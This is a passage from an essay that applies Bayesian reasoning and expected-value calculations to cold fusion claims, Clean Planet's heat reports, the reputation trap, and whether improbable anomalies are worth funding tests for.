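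Fixing a deadline and a procedure for disagreements in advance was good practice, and he conceded the half of the bet that went against him. The bet's weak point was that it depended on whether the evidence was convincing, which was what they disagreed about. A bet on an event, such as an outside laboratory measuring at least 10 watts in a blind test, would have been easier to settle. Tanzella was independent of the company but not of the field, since SRI had worked on cold fusion for decades.

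In 2022 Price went further and gave a probability of at least 80% that Clean Planet, the Japanese company developing boilers with Miura, really had devices producing large amounts of heat that chemistry could not explain. He started from a timeline on the company's website, which listed a 100-watt model device in 2018 and tests of one-kilowatt prototypes from May 2021. He wrote that the timeline must exist for some reason, so a reader has to divide 100% probability among three explanations: the claims are true, the company is sincerely mistaken, or somebody is deceiving the public. He thought deception was vanishingly unlikely and put the probability of a sincere mistake below 20%.

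This is a fair way to make sceptics commit themselves, but the result depends on the numbers the reader chooses. Someone who first gave excess heat of this kind a 2% chance could reach 80% (odds of 4 to 1) only if Clean Planet's announcements were about 200 times more likely with real excess heat than without it. Rossi's story makes a factor that large hard to accept, because it included independent tests, industrial partners and steady reports of progress, yet Price himself no longer believed that the device worked. With a Bayes factor of 10, which seems generous, reaching 80% takes a prior of about 29%.

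Price answers that Clean Planet is only a small part of thirty years of serious work, so its claims start from a respectable probability. His case therefore rests much more on the old literature than on the company. Critics reply that parapsychology also has many positive papers. Supporters can point out that the average precognition effect is tiny, while the 157 measurements of excess power that Storms and Grimshaw plotted range from 0.005 to 183 watts, with a mean of 12.7. That makes chance and selective reporting much less plausible explanations for cold fusion than for parapsychology, but it does not rule out faulty calorimetry.

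Clean Planet and Miura planned a prototype boiler for 2022 and commercial sale in 2023. Neither company met the sale date, and the Tokyo government was still funding development in 2025. New energy technologies are often late, so the delay does not refute the 80% probability that the heat is real, but it does lower it, and by more if the claimed progress was greater. If the companies had only a 40% chance of having a boiler on sale by now, assuming the heat is real, the absence of one lowers the 80% to about 71%. But a reader who took the timeline at face value, with kilowatt prototypes already under test in 2021, should have put that chance nearer 80%, which lowers the probability to about 44%.

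### Do the two sides disagree about priors or about errors?

Most people who argue about cold fusion do not say whether they think the effect is improbable to begin with or the experiments are unreliable. The table uses invented figures to separate the two. It gives the posterior probability for several priors and false-report rates, assuming 10 positive results in 100 independent attempts and a hit rate of 0.15.

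| Prior probability | e = 0.02 | e = 0.06 | e = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.15% | 0.0001% | 0.00003% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 61% | 0.11% | 0.03% |
| 1 in 10 | 99.4% | 11% | 3.6% |

The three people in the left-hand column agree that false reports are rare and differ only in their priors, but one thinks the effect is almost certainly not real, one thinks it slightly more likely real than not, and one is nearly sure it is real. The three people in the middle row have the same prior but end up at 61%, 0.11% and 0.03% because they have different views of calorimetry.

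For people without extreme priors, the error rate e matters more than the prior. Raising the prior from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 multiplies the odds by 111, while lowering e from 0.10 to 0.02 multiplies them by about 4,600. A supporter and a sceptic who would both have given cold fusion a 0.1% to 10% chance in 1989 are therefore mostly arguing about how often careful laboratories report heat that is not there.

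More data can narrow a disagreement about the starting probability but widen one about e. Suppose another 100 laboratories try and 10 of them again report the effect. If e is 0.02, the person who started at one in a million rises from 0.15% to about 70%, and is catching up with the others. Two people who both started at 1 in 1,000 but disagree about e move further apart. The one who believes e is 0.02 goes from 61% to 99.96%, and the one who believes it is 0.10 goes from 0.03% to 0.01%. Both have applied Bayes' rule correctly, and given their own value of e, each has good reason to think the new results confirm what they already believed.

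This may explain much of the frustration on both sides. Price felt many of his critics were ignoring the recent work, and recommended that they watch colleagues who were closer to it. But a critic who thinks the field's calorimetry often gives false heat will not change their view much after reading another twenty reports, and would learn far more from a large set of blanks run on the same instruments. A critic who objects to the nuclear physics can accept that the error rate is low and still be unconvinced by ten positive results, though enough of them would eventually be convincing. Asking critics what result would change their minds usually reveals which kind they are.

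### Do scientists change their minds as much as they should?

McDiarmid, Tullett and colleagues (2021), in *Psychologists update their beliefs about effect sizes after replication studies*, tested whether scientists' beliefs change as Bayes' rule requires. They asked research psychologists how large they thought certain effects were, before and after four large replication projects reported their results. The psychologists changed their estimates by about as much as they had predicted they would, but by less than Bayes' rule required if they trusted the new data. Personal investment in an effect did not seem to reduce how much they changed their estimates, and there was no sign that they became more critical of a replication when it went against them.

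This is better than the stereotype of scientists who never give up their theories, but updating was relatively easy in that setting. The replications were large, the teams had published their plans beforehand, and a psychologist could accept a smaller effect without giving up a career's work. A cold fusion researcher who accepts that the heat is an error loses the whole subject, while a physicist who accepts that it is real has much less personally to revise but risks colleagues' ridicule, which Price calls the "reputation trap". These pressures would make cold fusion researchers update too little on evidence against the heat, and physicists too little on evidence for it.

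Prediction markets offer a way around this, because traders who let pride affect their judgement lose money. In these markets people buy and sell contracts that pay out if a study replicates, and the price serves as a probability. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) pooled four forecasting projects covering 103 findings in the social and behavioural sciences. The markets correctly predicted 73% of the outcomes. The average of participants' survey answers correlated with the outcomes almost as strongly as the market prices did, so much of the benefit came from asking many informed people.

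Prediction markets with 73% accuracy are useful when about half of the findings replicate, but if they are equally good at spotting true and false findings, a favourable forecast has a Bayes factor of only about 2.7. It would raise the probability of an anomaly with a prior of 1 in 1,000 to only 0.27%. In practice, traders would know about the low prior and allow for it. The price would then already reflect the theory behind that prior, so a reader should not count the theory again.

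Markets also work poorly for very improbable claims that take years to settle. Suppose a contract pays £1 if some laboratory demonstrates cold fusion to an agreed standard within three years, and it trades at 5 pence. A sceptic who is certain that no laboratory will succeed can put up 95 pence to win 5. That is a return of about 5% over three years, less than many savings accounts pay. The sceptic therefore has little reason to bet, and the price can stay at 5 pence even if nearly everyone who knows the subject thinks the chance is far lower than 5%. The replication markets avoided this problem because their questions concerned ordinary findings and were settled within months.

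## When an improbable claim is still worth testing

Someone who is almost sure that cold fusion is not real can still have a good reason to pay for an experiment on it, because the decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on how likely the claim is.

### Inductive risk

Philosophers call the risk of accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one on uncertain evidence "inductive risk." Heather Douglas, a philosopher of science, argues that the consequences of each error should affect how much evidence a decision needs. Messinger and colleagues quote two of her examples. Emergency rooms admit many patients who turn out to be healthy, because sending home someone with a heart attack is much worse. Criminal courts let some guilty people go free to avoid convicting innocent ones.

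If wrongly accepting a claim costs A and wrongly dismissing it costs D, one should act as if it were true when its probability is above

*A ÷ (A + D)*

Suppose that sending a heart attack patient home is 99 times as bad as an unnecessary admission. The hospital should then admit anyone with more than a 1% chance of a heart attack. If convicting an innocent person is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, a court should convict only above 91%. If the prior is 1 in 1,000 in both cases, the hospital needs evidence with a Bayes factor of about 10, and the court needs a Bayes factor of nearly 10,000.

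The costs and benefits of a test determine how probable a claim must be to be worth testing. Cheap energy would be worth a great deal, so cold fusion could be worth testing even if it is improbable, but that value does not make deuterium any more likely to fuse.

Douglas argues that scientists should think about the consequences of their errors, because we expect everyone else to. It still seems better for a calorimetry paper to report only a probability and leave the decisions to its readers, who face different ones. But a panel that advises on funding has to weigh the consequences of being wrong.

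Messinger and colleagues criticise the Energy Research Advisory Board's 1989 panel for looking for convincing evidence that cold fusion was real. They think that with so much at stake, it should have asked for convincing evidence that cold fusion was not real. The criticism is partly fair, because the panel's report does not discuss the consequences of wrongly dismissing cold fusion. But nobody can give convincing evidence against an effect that fails to appear for unknown reasons, so under their standard such claims could never be dismissed. The panel also recommended modest support for focused experiments but no special programme, which is close to what someone who thought cold fusion improbable but important would have recommended.

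### What a test is worth

A test is worth funding when

*prior × chance the test detects the effect × benefit > cost*

The prior here is the probability just before the test, given all earlier evidence. Suppose a reader gives cold fusion a 1 in 10,000 chance, a test would detect a real effect half the time, and a real effect would be worth $1 trillion. The test is then worth 1/10,000 × 0.5 × $1 trillion, or $50 million. Google's programme cost about $10 million, so with the same benefit and chance of detection, it was worth funding for anyone who gave cold fusion more than a 1 in 50,000 chance.

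The prior is still the chance that nuclear theory leaves out something important, not the tiny fusion rate the theory predicts. *Probing the Improbable* (2008), a paper on low-probability, high-stakes risks, recommends the same allowance for faulty theories, models and calculations when estimating the probability of any rare event.

The benefit is harder to estimate than the prior. The trillion-dollar figure applies only to the strong claim, that palladium cells make useful heat, because a few extra neutrons would not supply useful energy. Even if the heat is real, it might be too small or too unreliable to use. Messinger and colleagues accept that nobody knows whether the research would lead to applications, or how much applications would add to the alternatives. If a real effect had a 1 in 20 chance of becoming a trillion-dollar energy source, its expected benefit would be $50 billion.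 The table gives the value of a test that detects a real effect half the time. All the figures are illustrative.

| Probability before the test | Value if the benefit is $1 trillion | Value if the benefit is $50 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $25 billion | $1.25 billion |
| 1 in 2,500 | $200 million | $10 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $50 million | $2.5 million |
| 1 in a million | $500,000 | $25,000 |

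A full calculation also subtracts the expected cost of a false alarm. Price thinks this cost is small, just some wasted time and money. But if a test has a 1% chance of a false positive, and a false positive would lead people to spend $500 million following it up, the expected cost is $5 million. That is small compared with the value of a test worth $50 million, but it is more than the entire value of one worth $2.5 million.

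False alarms also damage institutions' reputations. In June 1988 *Nature* published results by the French immunologist Jacques Benveniste that, if confirmed, would have lent credibility to homeopathy. The journal received considerable criticism even though it had printed a sceptical editorial. Messinger and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why its editor, John Maddox, took a hard line on cold fusion nine months later.

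### Price's low bar

Price (2023) states the general principle in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, an essay prompted by the debate over whether artificial intelligence threatens human existence. The worse a possible failure would be, the more improbable it has to be before we can safely ignore it. In 2019 Price had applied the same principle to missed opportunities, with the example of hungry sailors, who need to watch for islands as well as icebergs.

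Price suggested that nobody should ignore a 5% chance of interesting new physics, let alone of carbon-free energy. His critics accepted the principle but thought that the probability of cold fusion was far below 5%. *Cold fusion back in the spotlight (courtesy of Templeton)*, a sceptical reply to his 2015 essay published by Why Evolution Is True, also in 2015, deferred to the scientific consensus and added that the missing gamma rays alone put cold fusion in strong doubt. That is a good reason not to believe in cold fusion, but by the formula, a $10 million test could still be worthwhile at a probability thousands of times lower than 5%.

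In 2019 the three judges of Price's bets, all physicists, decided that neither Rossi nor Brillouin Energy had shown that the claimed heat was more likely real than not. But they were more open than some of Price's opponents to the idea that the field deserved serious attention.

People who accept this principle can still disagree about the probability. In the table, someone who gives cold fusion a 5% chance should be willing to spend 50,000 times as much on a test as someone who gives it a chance of 1 in a million. Price puts the probability that Clean Planet's heat is real at 80% or more, so he hardly needs a low threshold to justify testing it.

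### The reputation trap

Price attributes the lack of attention to what he calls a reputation trap. Scientists who take cold fusion seriously risk damaging their own reputations, so most stay away. Those already working on it have such poor reputations that other scientists don't consider their evidence. Price thinks the reasoning is circular, because people dismiss new results as pseudoscience, and believe the subject is pseudoscience because the replications failed in 1989.

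There is good evidence that the stigma exists. Carl Gotzmer, chief scientist at a US Navy laboratory that began its own investigation after Google's, said that people who had tried this work considered it "a career ender". In 2009 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* sent Robert Duncan, a physicist at the University of Missouri, to examine a cold fusion laboratory in Israel. Duncan had assumed the claims had been discredited, but came back thinking the heat was real. After the broadcast, an angry Ivy League professor telephoned him and refused to go through the data.

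The charge of circularity is less convincing, since critics who think false reports of heat are common would learn little from another such report. Price also accepts that reputation usually helps to keep standards up. But choosing not to work on a subject is different from punishing a colleague who does, because the punishment makes it less likely that anyone will find out who is right.

Stigma can also make a test less valuable. If the best experimenters stay away and the chance of detecting a real effect falls from 50% to 10%, a test that was worth $50 million is worth only $10 million. This lower value makes the funding stalemate ARPA-E hoped to end even harder to break.

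Price proposed a prize for the first reliable replication of the Utah results above some commercial level of power. This should appeal to sceptics, who would expect to pay out very little. If cold fusion has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being real, correct awards of a $100 million prize would cost at most $10,000 on average. But a 1% chance that the judges are fooled would add $1 million to that average, so the organisers would need to spend most of their effort on the judging. A prize also does not help researchers who cannot afford to do the experiment.

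### A field without critics

The reputation trap affects the quality of the evidence as well as the amount. In *Whatever Happened to Cold Fusion?*, Goodstein (1994) described a conference on Maui in December 1993 that looked like an ordinary scientific meeting, with 250 scientists and more than 150 papers. But refereed journals were all but closed to the field, so its papers did not get the usual scrutiny. The researchers also felt under siege and rarely criticised each other, for fear of giving outsiders more ammunition. As a result, Goodstein wrote, they tended to accept experiments and theories at face value, and "crackpots flourish".

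Several groups reported excess heat from ordinary water, and the claim was worth testing because either answer mattered to everyone at the conference. Other groups, including Francesco Scaramuzzi's near Rome, had used ordinary water as a control and found excess heat only with heavy water. If the reports were correct, ordinary water was not a valid control, and if they were wrong, some of the field's calorimeters were measuring heat that wasn't there. When Scaramuzzi reported on the conference to physicists in Rome, he said only that in his opinion the ordinary-water results "have not been consolidated".

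When a field loses its critics, more false reports survive. Suppose, for illustration, that experimenters report an effect 80% of the time when it is real and 10% of the time when it is not, and that in an ordinary field referees and rivals catch four-fifths of the false reports before anyone else relies on them. The false-report rate is then 2%, and a report has a Bayes factor of 40. Without the critics, the Bayes factor is only 8. Supporters can reasonably complain that stigma discourages independent tests, but the lack of critics is also a reason to trust the existing positive results less.

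Rewards can also distort the evidence. When Scaramuzzi's group detected bursts of neutrons in April 1989, the Italian energy agency that employed him had gone four months without funding. Within days of the announcement, parliament approved the agency's money, and Scaramuzzi received a promotion he had long deserved. Goodstein, an old friend, vouched for his integrity and said he had not been promoted earlier because he refused to join a political party. But an agency that owed its budget and prestige to cold fusion was poorly placed to check the work for errors.

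Goodstein did not believe in cold fusion, because he found the theoretical arguments against it convincing, but he was impressed by Scaramuzzi's cells and data. He thought the experiments needed "critical examination by accomplished rivals intent on proving them wrong". Paying for this would be worthwhile even for someone who expects the rivals to succeed, since a convincing explanation of the heat would let other people stop working on the problem.

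### Why this anomaly and not another?

In November 2026 the science writer George Musser, whose essay on cold fusion appeared in Quanta Magazine, objected that a thousand other anomalies deserve scientists' attention just as much. Cold fusion gets attention, he argued, because of a past falsehood. Price had interested him in the subject that spring by sending him the paper on gatekeeping, which a journal had just rejected.

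Musser's argument is a serious challenge to a low bar for testing. Giving each of a thousand anomalies a $10 million test would cost $10 billion. If the Utah result was wrong, it gives no reason to test deuterium in palladium over any other possible source of unexpected heat. The later positive papers do not fully solve this problem, because people would not have run most of those experiments without the 1989 announcement. Hundreds of attempts to find almost any effect will produce some false reports, so a famous mistake can accumulate more supporting papers than an obscure one.

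Price replied later that month, citing Goodstein, who had been responsible for investigating allegations of fraud at Caltech. Goodstein concluded that both sides had made many mistakes but that these were "honest errors". His conclusion is a good answer to anyone who thinks the field began with a lie, and it removes one reason for treating its members as disreputable. It does not answer the argument about attention, because an honest mistake is no better a reason than a lie to single out palladium.

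Price's principle is a better answer to the problem of the thousand anomalies. They do not all deserve testing equally, because most would not lead to a new source of energy even if they were real. An unexplained line in a spectrum might be more likely to be real than cold fusion and still be much less worth testing.

### Invented benefits and rival uses

If large benefits justify testing improbable claims, a promoter can justify testing almost anything by naming a large enough benefit. An inventor who says that a machine would be worth $1,000 trillion could ask for $50 million even if the chance that it works is 1 in 10 million. Nobody can reliably tell a probability of 1 in 10 million from one of 1 in 10 billion, so such a calculation is of little use. A funder can limit the problem by assigning the same benefit to every proposed source of cheap energy, then comparing cold fusion, hydrinos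 and perpetual motion machines on how likely they are to work and how well they can be tested.

A test can be worth more than it costs and still be a worse use of the money than another project. Suppose a $20 million battery project has a 5% chance of producing an improvement worth $10 billion. Its expected benefit is $500 million, or $25 for every dollar spent. A $10 million cold fusion test that has an expected benefit of $50 million returns only $5 per dollar. Both are worth more than they cost, but a funder who can afford only one should choose the battery project. Different numbers could easily reverse the comparison, and funders may reasonably put a small share of their budget into long shots.

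Each failed test should also lower the estimated probability that the effect is real. If a test had a 50% chance of detecting a real effect, its failure reduces a probability of 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 20,000. With a benefit of $1 trillion, the first test is worth $50 million, the second $25 million, the third $12.5 million and the fourth just over $6 million. If each costs $10 million, the funder should stop after three failures. The total value of all the tests can never exceed the original probability multiplied by the benefit, which is $100 million here.

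Funders have already spent a large part of that sum. Japan's trade ministry committed $30 million over four years in the 1990s, and Google, ARPA-E and the European Union have since provided roughly $10 million each. If supporters are right that few of these projects met the conditions the effect needs, the value of the next test also depends on its chance of meeting them. A test with a 10% chance is worth a fifth as much as one with a 50% chance.
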